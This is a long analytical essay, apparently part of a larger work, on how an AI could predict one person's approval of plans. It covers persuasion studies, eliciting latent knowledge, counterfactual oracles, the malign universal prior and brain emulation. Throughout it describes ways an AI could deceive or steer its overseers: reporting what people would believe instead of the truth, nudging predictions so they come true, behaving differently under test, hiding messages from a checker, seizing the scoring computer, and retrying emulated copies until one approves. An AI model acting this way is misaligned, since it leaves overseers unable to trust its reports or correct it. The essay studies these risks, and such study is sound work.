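The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote 294-word replies in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accuracy seemed to matter little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

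When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again between five and ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. This fading wouldn't protect Hugh, who decides about the house at the end of his afternoon. He might feel differently by spring, after the house had been sold.

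These experiments don't show that an AI could get Hugh to approve of whatever it proposed. The average effect was only 13 points, the persuaders were strangers, and people had minutes to think rather than hours. But the researchers told the AI which side to argue, whereas a system searching for high ratings could choose both the plan and the argument to suit Hugh. The evidence on whether tailoring helps is mixed. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), one study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects from personalisation. None of these studies used a near-perfect model of the person.

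### What the system knows and what it reports

Hugh might get around his ignorance by asking whether he would approve if he knew everything the system knows about the plan. To answer, the system has to put what it knows into terms he understands and then predict his reaction. Greater capability helps it predict the reaction but may make the explanation harder, because a more capable system may think in terms further from Hugh's. The system can explain the waste depot in one sentence, but it may need more than that to explain why another plan is dangerous.

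Christiano, Cotra and Xu's example of the AI that guards a diamond is about this difficulty. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, and the AI's internal model includes the theft. The reporter that predicts what people would believe, which they call the *human simulator*, would answer a question about the diamond like this:

1. It uses the AI's internal model to work out what the camera will show.
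2. It works out what a person who watched that footage would believe.
3. It reports that belief, which is that the diamond is safe.

The information about the theft is available at step 1, but the human simulator does not use it. A direct translator, the reporter the designers want, would report that the diamond is gone.

A weak system might find translation easier than human simulation, since it can't simulate a person well. A superintelligent one can easily predict what people will believe, so this obstacle disappears. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter for the computation it uses, in the hope that simulating a person's reasoning would take more computation than translating. But that helps only while translation takes less, and translation may require a lot of computation if the AI represents the world in very unfamiliar terms.

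Researchers have since looked for signs of what language models know in their internal activity. In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues searched for patterns that, like truth, give a statement and its negation opposite values. The method needs no labels from people, who might be wrong. But in 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed that many patterns unrelated to truth pass the same test. When they added an invented character's opinion to the text, the method sometimes found a pattern that tracked this opinion instead of the truth, which is close to what a human simulator does.

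Other results are more encouraging. Also in 2023, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the text. They then trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity in cases without Bob. When Bob did appear, the best detector recovered 89 per cent of the difference in accuracy, on one standard measure, between truthful and untruthful settings. It recovered 75 per cent on questions harder than those in its training. Models can evidently retain the right answer while giving a wrong one, and a detector can find it. But the researchers had created the errors and could look up the true answers.

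The same limitation applies to the label-free search in Anthropic's automated research, which people could judge only because they had correct labels to compare it with. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a reporter's honesty on checkable questions is limited evidence that it is honest on questions people can't check.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Hugh reads the prediction, so it may influence his answer, although the discussion so far has assumed that it doesn't. *Computation Hazards*, a 2012 summary of ideas about dangerous computations, notes that an accurate predictor has to allow for the effect of its prediction. If several different predictions would each come true once announced, the predictor has to choose among them, which gives it some control over whoever reads the prediction.

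Suppose Hugh would approve the sale 60% of the time if left alone, but tends to defer to a system that is nearly always right. Training penalises the system by the squared difference between its prediction and his answer, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0.

| Prediction Hugh reads | Chance that he then approves | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

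The prediction of 0.6 describes Hugh's own judgement, but it gets the worst penalty. Training for accuracy would favour 0.9, and Hugh would then approve 90 per cent of the time. The system's record would look excellent because it had made him more predictable, which it could do without intending to manipulate him.

An early suggestion, which *Computation Hazards* also describes, was to ask the predictor what it would have predicted if nobody had asked. An extremely accurate predictor might treat that situation as impossible and reply that somebody would have asked anyway. Nobody could score its prediction either, because the situation never happens.

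Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* gets around this by making it happen occasionally. (An oracle, in this field, is an AI that only answers questions.) For Hugh, it would work as follows:

1. The system commits to a prediction p of whether he will approve.
2. A random draw, which the system can't predict or affect, decides what happens next. With a small probability ε, such as 1 in 100, a machine erases the prediction before anyone reads it.
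3. If the machine erases the prediction, Hugh spends his afternoon thinking and gives his answer. The system's score is −(answer − p)².
4. Otherwise, Hugh reads the prediction and uses it as he likes. The score is zero whatever he does.

The expected score is therefore

−ε × E[(answer − p)² given erasure]

The best choice of p is 0.6, the chance that Hugh approves when he has read nothing. The size of ε affects how often the system gets a score, but not which prediction is best. Announcing 0.9 no longer helps, because it can influence Hugh only when the system gets no score.

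This works unusually well for predicting approval, since people want to know what Hugh would conclude for himself. It works less well for forecasts that people want to act on. A flood forecast, for example, would describe what will happen if nobody reads it, and may no longer be true once people have read it and built a wall.

With ε at 1 in 100, Hugh has to make 10,000 decisions to get 100 scored predictions, and each of those 100 takes an afternoon. He also has to manage without the prediction in every erased case, including urgent ones. A larger ε gives him more feedback, but he can use fewer of the predictions.

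The erasure also has to be complete. Suppose the machine erases Monday's prediction, but Hugh asks again on Tuesday and reads the new prediction before he answers. Monday's score then depends on an answer that Tuesday's prediction influenced. If the same system makes both predictions, it can again score well by pushing him towards 0.9. The same could happen if Hugh's sister has a similar adviser and tells him what it predicted. If many people used such systems, Hugh would have to avoid all of their predictions about the sale until he had answered.

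A system capable enough to take over the computer that keeps the scores could get around the whole arrangement. The argument also assumes that the system aims only at its score. If training produced a system with some other aim, a misleading prediction would affect its score in one case in 100, while Hugh would read the prediction in the other 99. Even if everything works, the system learns to predict what Hugh would say on his own, including his mistakes.

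### Explanations that contain other agents

Hugh's past answers fit many possible explanations, so a predictor needs some way of weighing them. One very general method, in theory, is a *universal prior*, which gives every program able to generate the data a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. The predictor discards every program that gets part of the record wrong, except that programs whose output is partly random lose weight instead. It then predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights. No real computer can do this exactly, but theorists use it as a model of ideal prediction.

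This idea could be used to define Hugh mathematically, as the simplest program that reproduces his behaviour. But Christiano (2011) observed in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the universe has a short description, the simplest program may describe the whole universe, which reveals nothing about Hugh on his own. If somebody with much greater resources were simulating Hugh, they could also control what the definition picks out by altering his surroundings.

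He turned this into a more general argument in 2016:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life eventually develops in a few of them.
2. Some of these beings discover that their universe is simple. They realise that the universal prior therefore gives it a lot of weight, so what they do can affect predictions made with the prior.
3. A few of them care about what happens in other universes. They work out where somebody is likely to be using the prior for an important decision, and what data that person would have.
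4. They reproduce that data somewhere in their universe that a short program could read as output.
5. The program they live in now has a perfect record. When the important decision comes, they choose the next prediction to suit themselves.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which uses another name for the universal prior, gives a shorter version of the argument: many programs contain agents with preferences, and these agents will try to influence the prior and can do so effectively.

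This explanation could be shorter than one in which Hugh simply gives the answers, because the honest program has to specify where in the universe to find Hugh's record. Suppose that picking it out from everything in the universe takes 100 bits. The beings consider only records used to make important decisions, so suppose that picking Hugh's out of those takes 40 bits. Suppose another 30 bits cover the chance that such beings exist, try this and find a suitable output. The total is 70 bits, so their program starts with 2³⁰, or about a billion, times the weight of the honest one. More data wouldn't help, because both programs get every past answer right.

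Made-up figures like these settle nothing, and much of the dispute is about the real ones.

 

Christiano thought that the beings would need very little motivation. If they cared about other universes just enough to have a 1 per cent chance of trying this, that would add about 7 bits. He guessed that programs of this kind might have at least a millionth or a billionth of the total weight, far more than most explanations of a particular record have.

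*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the beings can't tell which part of their universe the program outputs, because nothing they observe depends on it. Even a small program with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, has 3⁸⁰ possibilities, and no amount of intelligence would help the beings guess the right one. Christiano replied that most of these possibilities produce rubbish, and that the honest explanation has the same problem, since a rule that happens to read the data from one particular hard drive on Earth is also very unlikely. Beings trying to be read could build conspicuous signals and use many channels at once.

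Christiano is right that only the comparison between the two explanations matters. But he gives no calculation that would settle that comparison, and he concedes that the ordinary record has some advantages, such as appearing earlier in history.

A different objection is that the beings can't do the necessary research. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone using an approximation, but that person's computer would have to run the beings' own universe as one program among many, and the copy would lag far behind the original. By the time the beings saw somebody read their output, it would be too late for them to choose it.

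A commenter replied that agents can often influence a process without reproducing it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. The post's author answered that an idealised theory can leave out something small that changes the whole result. For example, a model of a wing that ignores the thin layer of air next to its surface gets the forces badly wrong.

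### Penalising computation

The usual remedy is to penalise programs for running time as well as length. If each doubling of running time adds one bit to the penalty, simulating a universe for 10¹⁰⁰ steps adds about 332 bits, far more than the 30-bit lead in the example.

The honest program also simulates a universe before it gets to Hugh, so it receives a similar penalty. A quick, rough model of him would probably score better than both programs. That model contains no scheming civilisations, but it may well be a model of how he reacts to summaries. A penalty on computation therefore removes one source of bad predictions but loses some accuracy, and it doesn't favour the explanation people want.

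The penalty may not keep the other agents out either. Cohen's sealed-room design originally used a penalty of this kind, and he offered prizes for good criticism. Christiano won one for suggesting that simulated aliens could convert a simple model of the world into a fast approximation of it. By 2020, Cohen had replaced the design's prior with a very different one, and his safety argument relied on a new assumption about how much memory different models need.

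Practical prediction methods already limit computation, because nobody can wait for a program to simulate a universe. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* takes this as a reason to doubt that the argument applies to anything people would build. The commenter disagreed that every good method favours explanations that are quick to compute, since physicists accept theories that would take immense computation to simulate. The commenter also thought that if a predictor used its computation perfectly, an agent inside it couldn't predict any better, but real predictors don't use theirs perfectly.

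Today's neural networks don't search through all programs in order of length, so the story about distant civilisations is weak evidence about them. It is a better argument against defining Hugh's approval as whatever a universal prior would predict, because that definition would use that idealised predictor directly. Trained systems still raise a less exotic version of the worry, that a treacherous model could predict well only until a decision matters.

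### Whether a capability limit can still help

Bootstrapping keeps each new predictor less capable than its overseer. Once a predictor exceeds every available overseer, including teams of people with trusted AI helpers, its developers can restore that gap only by making the predictor weaker. *Computation Hazards* recommends limiting the size of computations, but accepts that this will generally keep a system below general intelligence. Such a limit can prevent a predictor from becoming superintelligent, but it can't make a superintelligent predictor trustworthy.

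Developers can still limit what the predictor does. If it only rates plans that Hugh's solicitor has drawn up, it can't search billions of others for one that exploits his weaknesses. Armstrong gives the example of 25 yes-or-no decisions, which allow only about 33 million possible futures. He thinks a set that small is unlikely to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions would switch on an AI that aims at approval.

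Limiting what Hugh reads may also help, because a single number gives the predictor much less opportunity to persuade him than a conversation does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that restricting an AI to shorter, slower messages removed its lead over coached debaters, but it was still about as persuasive as they were. A superintelligent system might also choose its 50 words much better than current models do.

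All these limits make the predictor less useful, and people will be tempted to relax them as its track record grows. Someone other than the predictor also has to enforce them. The limits reduce the harm that a wrong or dishonest prediction can do, which may be enough for Hugh to consult the system about his solicitor's plans. But they give him no reason to believe the number on his screen is the system's best forecast. For that he would need evidence about how the system produces its predictions.

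## Predictors built from brain scans

Engineers who had copied the workings of Hugh's brain would have evidence of that kind, because their predictor would reach its answers the way he does. This reasoning applies only to a working copy, but researchers have proposed two other uses for brain data. An AI's designers could use it to define mathematically whose approval the AI should seek. They could also add it to the letters and past ratings that an ordinary predictor learns from.

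### A mathematical definition of Hugh

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, used brain data to define a goal for an AI. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that settles what it should value, instead of a list of values. With Hugh as the subject, the definition works like this:

1. Engineers record a large amount of data from Hugh's brain.
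2. They define H as the model, out of all possible models, that best explains the data.
3. They define T as a hypothetical computer with unlimited memory and speed. H can use it for as long as he likes.
4. When H has finished, he outputs a number, U, between 0 and 1.
5. The AI chooses its actions to make U as high as possible.

Nobody carries out steps 2 to 4. They define a number just as "the trillionth digit of pi" defines a digit, whether or not anyone calculates it. The AI can still influence U because H has enough computing power to simulate the AI and base the number on what it does. U is therefore a rating of the AI's conduct by a version of Hugh with unlimited time and help.

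The AI can act on the result of this enormous calculation without running it. Anyone can tell that the trillionth prime is odd without finding it, and an AI could similarly work out that H would give torture a low rating. Christiano argued that if the AI can reason as well as people, it will avoid whatever people suspect H would rate badly. It could also learn about H by watching people or asking them questions.

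Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it was an adequate way to control an AI, and he told readers they wouldn't want to run an AI with this goal. But he said a precise version made it easier to find the problems.

### Whether H would still be Hugh

Readers found many problems. One compared H to someone kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer a single moral question. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H could use the computer to build a pleasant place to work and simulate some colleagues. But he conceded that H's values might change in other ways. For instance, H would soon realise that he was hypothetical, and might change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

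Another reader thought that H and his companions might conclude that selfishness was right and direct the AI to serve them instead of the people outside. H might also never finish, because a computer that can simulate anything offers endless distractions, or because he could accidentally start a calculation that never ends. Christiano suggested stopping anything that ran for more than, say, a million years, but he eventually wanted H to be able to run calculations of any length, which rules out a fixed limit.

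Most of these worries disappear if H gets only an afternoon, which is all Hugh needs for the house. But H would then be no wiser than Hugh is after an afternoon, and Christiano wanted a goal that could guide a powerful AI indefinitely. When a reader asked how one old scan could account for later changes in people, he answered that H only starts the process. H could simulate the kinds of people humans later become and let them take part.

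The scan might not pick out Hugh. Christiano had warned a year earlier that the simplest explanation of the data may describe the whole universe, or someone simulating Hugh.

### What the AI does before it knows the answer

The AI doesn't have to run the calculation, but it might try. One reader worried that it could use up the universe's resources to find out what H would say. Another replied that an AI clever enough to see that H's wishes require it to take over the world should also see that it must do this without destroying anything. The second reader was more concerned that an AI with realistic computing power would be unable to do anything at all.

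The reply about destruction depends on the order in which the AI learns things. More computers are useful for almost any goal, so an AI could learn that it wants them well before it learns that H would object to how it gets them.

The strongest objection uses a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to compute from a file but practically impossible to turn back into the file. Suppose the designers give the AI only a hash of the brain data, and the definition of H begins with an exhaustive search for the data that produced it. The definition still picks out the same H, and people know that H would object to torture because they know where the hash came from. The AI can't work this out from the definition alone, so it can't always follow the reasoning that people can.

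Christiano's post had already considered an AI that can't reason about H the way people can. He argued that such an AI only has to recognise that people are good at predicting one another, since it could then use their understanding, for instance by asking them. The reader who raised the objection quoted this argument but wondered what the AI could ask, since nobody knows how to define torture formally. The reader also doubted that an AI with limited computing power could get a usable model of a person even from unscrambled data.

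Language models have made Christiano's argument more convincing, since people can now discuss torture with an AI in ordinary English. But an AI that learns about H this way relies on its learned model of people, whose reliability was already in doubt. The brain data determines which answer is correct, but it gives no reason to believe that the AI has found that answer.

Christiano later returned to the idea in his work on eliciting latent knowledge. He acknowledged that an AI able to gain power might still be unable to reason about the 2012 definition. His newer version relies on predicting what people living in the real world under their AI's protection will say they want to happen next. But these people may have a reason to hide their regrets. If a future Hugh realises that selling the house was a mistake and says so, the AI will steer towards a future where that version of him never exists.

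### Copying the process

An *emulation*, a running computer model of Hugh's brain, would produce an answer that people could read. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations, which only have to match what a system does. An emulation also has to reproduce the causes inside the system, down to some chosen level of detail.

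Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If you ask it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that there isn't one. Language models built from interviews have the same problem as the diary model. Hugh may never have told anyone what the house means to his sister, but if he knows, that knowledge has some physical form in his brain, and a good enough scan would capture it.

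Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, asks how accurate such a copy has to be. (What he calls a simulation would be an emulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' terms.) He starts with a physical process D that would produce valuable information if it ran for long enough, such as Hugh thinking at his desk. S_D is a computer simulation of D that runs faster than the real thing. It is adequate if using it in place of D gives nearly the same expected value:

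value of using D − value of using S_D ≤ ε

where ε is a small loss that people are willing to accept.

The simulation can't match D exactly, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic. This means that tiny differences grow, and even an excellent copy of Hugh will soon be thinking slightly different thoughts. If a difference doubled every tenth of a second, for example, an error of one part in a billion would grow to full size in about three seconds.

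This is less of a problem than it sounds, because Hugh would also think different thoughts if he could live the same afternoon twice. If he would approve of a plan in 55 out of 100 repeats of that afternoon, his copy should approve about 55 per cent of the time too. Yudkowsky therefore asks which differences between Hugh and the simulation are acceptable. Ordinary variation of this kind is harmless, but a small error in modelling serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers, could turn the simulated person into a psychopath.

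Deciding which differences are harmless requires a judgement about what matters. Yudkowsky points out that a brain also computes whether its synapses (the connections between neurons) have activated an odd or even number of times, and nobody cares about preserving that. He hopes for a simpler standard of faithfulness that an AI could apply without understanding everything people value. The standard might rule out some harmless changes, as long as it rules out the terrible ones and still lets the copy run fast enough to be worthwhile.

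### Errors that point the same way

Checking each part of the copy separately may not be enough. Suppose the simulation gets the strength of every synapse wrong by about 0.1 per cent. If the errors are random and independent, the ones that are too high mostly cancel the ones that are too low. Over n synapses, the average error is about

0.1% / √n

If every synapse is 0.1 per cent too strong, nothing cancels.

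| Synapses | Average error if errors are random | Average error if all point the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.1% |

Over a million synapses, the shared error has a thousand times the effect on the average, although the two cases look the same at any single synapse. Yudkowsky makes the same point about changes small enough to be lost in thermal noise, which together may still shift something large, such as how anxious Hugh is or how readily he agrees.

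The brain does much more than average its synapses, so these figures don't predict how much Hugh's behaviour would change. They do suggest a way to look for shared errors. Suppose engineers compare simulated synapses with real ones, and each comparison is off by a random 10 per cent. A single comparison can't reveal a shared error of 0.1 per cent, but the average of 40,000 would be uncertain by only about 0.05 per cent, which is just precise enough to detect it. Engineers would find only the errors they thought to measure. If they pooled data on synapse strength, for example, they could still miss a shared error in how quickly synapses recover.

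Simplifying the model is likely to introduce errors shared across neurons, because engineers apply the same shortcut to every neuron. If a faster equation slightly overstates how long a neuron stays active, the same error will occur in billions of neurons.

### Telling the copy from the original

In a comment on Yudkowsky's entry, Christiano proposed a different standard, based on the adversarial training used for imitators. The model of the brain is adequate if a distinguisher as competent as the AI that built it can't tell it from the real brain by inputs and outputs alone. This standard allows for chaos, because a difference between the model's behavior and Hugh's doesn't help the distinguisher if Hugh's own behavior would vary just as much.

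Yudkowsky called the approach promising. In the exchange on Arbital, he says it seems very possible that if a reasonably smart judge can't detect any expected differences in how columns of neurons behave, the simulation of the whole person is faithful. Christiano himself named two limits:

- The test may be too strict. A perfect simulation is out of the question, so a good distinguisher may always find some trivial difference. Christiano thinks this affects only some processes and disappears if the output is a single yes or no.
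- It may also be too lenient, because an equally smart distinguisher can't always tell a bad simulation from a good one. For example, the simulation could hide messages in its output, like the imitator that produced photos of cat drawings.

Hugh's verdict on the house is a yes or no, so the distinguisher could use only the rate of approval, and the test would not be too strict for him. But the test might let a bad copy through, since a copy that gives the right answers about electricity suppliers could still be wrong about the house. Christiano considered also showing the distinguisher measurements from inside the simulated brain, but he didn't expect this to help much.

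A more basic difficulty is that current methods of mapping a brain's wiring destroy the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a process in which technicians preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. If Hugh has to die before anyone can build his emulation, nobody can ask him whether its answers are right. Engineers could compare them only with answers he gave before he died, about plans that somebody thought to show him. They couldn't check the emulation against Hugh on randomly chosen new plans, as they could check an imitator while he was alive.

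### People who exist only for a test

If an emulation of Hugh is conscious, switching it on may create a person, and deleting it may kill one. Yudkowsky worries about an AI that checks its methods by running millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each, which could amount to creating and killing millions of people. He would prefer the AI to test neurons, synapses and perhaps two connected columns of brain tissue, and infer from them that the whole brain will work.

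This makes shared errors harder to find, because an error too small to matter in two columns could still matter in a whole brain. Engineers may have to choose between a test that could miss the problem and one that could harm people. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that morally acceptable AI development has to avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration.

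Ordinary use of the emulation raises the same question. Engineers would probably start it from the same saved state for each plan, so that fatigue and earlier decisions didn't affect the answer. The copy would wake, think for an afternoon, give its verdict and stop. Over 10,000 plans, the copies would have more than four years of experience that no version of Hugh would remember. Running one copy continuously would avoid the repeated stopping, but after four years of judging plans he might no longer answer as Hugh would have when he was scanned.

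Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. A reader of an Asimov Press essay on emulation asked whether an emulation faithful enough to be useful in experiments would be owed the same protections as a person. The reply was that this seemed right for sufficiently sophisticated emulations. Hugh could consent to the procedure before his scan, but it isn't clear that this would bind a copy that later changed its mind.

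### How far emulation has come

No one can emulate a human brain, or even a worm's. An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity and a mathematical model that combines the two. Researchers have made the most progress on the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete maps of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, as well as complete maps of adult fruit fly brains. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons. Researchers have imaged a similar volume of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole, but people had fully checked only 104 of its about 16,000 neurons.

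Recording activity is harder because the animal has to be alive. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

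*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes two of the most advanced models. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published one based on the wiring of all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. When the researchers simulated the taste of sugar, its activity was reasonably close to recordings from real flies. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model couldn't fly or learn.

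The other, from Fudan University in China, simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). It ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The researchers had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, because such a scan is far too coarse to show individual neurons. The model was therefore not a copy of that person.

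The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole outer layer of a mouse's brain at rest. The model tracks voltages and ion flows within many compartments of each neuron, and the team presented it in November 2025. A month later, Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, stated that no one had yet produced a validated working model of any brain, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. Carboncopies is setting up a public challenge to test methods of building models from brain data.

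The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. At that rate, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons expects automation to reduce this to about $100 billion for the first human map at current equipment prices. His optimistic guess is that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

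That emulation would not help Hugh. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because engineers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic brain might show how some person would react to the offer, but it wouldn't contain Hugh's memories of his sister. Schons's estimate doesn't include the further step of emulating a particular person, with all their memories and personality.

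### The price of an afternoon

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which relies heavily on Zanichelli and colleagues' report, gives a central estimate of about $40,000 an hour for the cost of running a detailed emulation of a human brain. The emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. It could run at up to about five times human speed, but probably not much faster, because all the chips have to synchronise after every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time.

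A four-hour afternoon would therefore cost about $160,000 at normal speed or $32,000 at the highest speed. If Hugh's emulation judged 250 plans a year, as he could himself, it would cost between $8 million and $40 million a year. The AI model Claude produced most of the assessment's appendices, which contain much of the detailed working, and the author calls the estimates rough. The emulation would cost less than hiring a person like Hugh only if the estimates were too high by a factor of a hundred or more.

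According to the assessment, human-level AI will probably arrive before emulation. Its estimate for emulating a person, even with a superintelligent AI's help, is about six months if everything goes right, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, and engineers would want to test the whole procedure on a mouse. An AI that had to predict human approval in the meantime would need another method.

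Most existing models also leave out how synapses change with experience, so they can't form new memories. According to the assessment, such a copy might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Hugh needs an afternoon to reach a considered verdict, and at four o'clock he has to remember what he read in the contract at two. The rules for these changes are also the part researchers understand least. If they get the rules slightly wrong, the copy could resemble Hugh after years on a drug, recognisable but with a different temperament, and a short conversation might not reveal the difference.

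### Training a predictor on brain data

The remaining approach trains an ordinary AI on measurements of brain activity rather than copying a brain, in the hope that the measurements contain information about people's judgements that their answers don't.

One group tried this with moral reasoning by training four language models to predict brain scans from stories. The scans came from an older experiment at MIT, in which volunteers read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each from 1 to 4 while an fMRI scanner measured blood flow in their brains every two seconds. The group also trained the models on ETHICS, a set of moral questions with agreed answers, and compared them with models trained only on ETHICS.

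Across 450 training runs, the scans made no consistent difference. One of the four models improved by 1 percentage point on the harder ETHICS questions and 2.5 points on the ordinary ones, but these gains could have been due to chance. Training on the scans also didn't make the models' internal activity resemble the volunteers' brain activity more closely.

The researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that brain data can't help, and they are right. The language models date from 2021 or earlier and were tiny by today's standards. The scans were also very coarse, with only 1,024 numbers for the whole brain, or about one for every 84 million neurons. They measured blood flow, which is only an indirect sign of neural activity. Scans this coarse may not capture the difference between approval for the right reasons and approval for the wrong ones.

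In related research, Dapello and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to resemble recordings from macaques' brains, which made the networks harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures. Conversely, Binz and colleagues reported that training Centaur on people's choices made it better at predicting brain scans, although it had never trained on any. This suggests that behavioural data may already contain much of the information that coarse scans would add.

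None of these experiments tested predictions of one person's approval. To find out whether scans help with Hugh, researchers could train one predictor on his written record and another on the same record plus his scans, then compare them on plans neither had seen. They should also train a third on his record plus somebody else's scans. If that one improved just as much, the benefit would come from information about people in general, or merely from more robust training. Even a clear improvement would only be a better test score, because a predictor trained partly on brain data can still learn the wrong rule or report something other than its best forecast.

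### Where trust in an AI comes back

The case for an emulation rests instead on how accurately its parts are copied. If every kind of neuron in the copy behaves like the real kind, and the wiring matches Hugh's, the copy should respond to an unfamiliar plan much as he would, even if engineers never tested it on similar plans. That would be a great advantage over a trained predictor, which is least reliable on the unusual proposals an AI is likely to make.

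But people can't build the copy by hand. AI systems would do much of the work, and each job needs its own check.

| Job for an AI | How people could check it |
|---|---|
| Tracing neurons through images of brain slices | Compare a random sample with neurons that people have traced |
| Inferring how a neuron behaves from its structure | Record living neurons, scan them afterwards and compare |
| Simplifying the model so that it runs faster | Run the detailed and simplified versions of small pieces side by side |
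| Putting the question to the emulation and reporting its answer | Use a short, fixed program that people can read |

Tracing is the easiest step to trust because it is a narrow task that people can also do, only more slowly. According to Schons, PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, reduces human checking by a factor of about 80. Such a tool can make mistakes, including shared ones, but it has no information about how the brain will be used and does not evaluate Hugh's house.

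Inferring behaviour from structure is more worrying. Nobody can record every neuron in a large brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the result to larger brains. Hugh's emulation would therefore contain a trained predictor after all, trained on flies and fish but used to predict human neurons. This is distribution shift again, in billions of small predictions instead of one large one. The small predictions are easier to check, because a laboratory can compare them with the measured behaviour of thousands of neurons.

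Yudkowsky's problem is harder because he imagines giving the whole job to a powerful general AI. If that AI were trying to produce a particular verdict about the house, slightly biasing the emulation's serotonin might be enough. People who already trusted such an AI to copy Hugh honestly might as well ask it what Hugh would say. The emulation is still worth having if its engineering is easier to check than a verdict, which is plausible for individual neurons but less so when the AI uses methods that nobody else understands.

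Engineers could also end up with an ordinary predictor if the emulation is expensive to run and they train a smaller, cheaper network to give the same answers. The network would no longer contain Hugh's neurons, so the argument from copying the mechanism wouldn't apply to it. The emulation could still help check the network by supplying thousands of considered verdicts that the real Hugh never had time to give. But if the copy is conscious, it would have to live through an afternoon to produce each verdict.

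Even a perfect, honestly built copy of Hugh shares his weaknesses. He doesn't know about the waste depot, so his copy doesn't either. The copy is also easier to exploit than he is, because an AI can restart it and try again. If each way of presenting a bad plan had a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning his approval, an AI that tried 3,000 of them on fresh copies would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that worked. It could then report that approval as Hugh's considered answer. To prevent this, somebody other than that AI has to choose how to present the plan and has to record every run.
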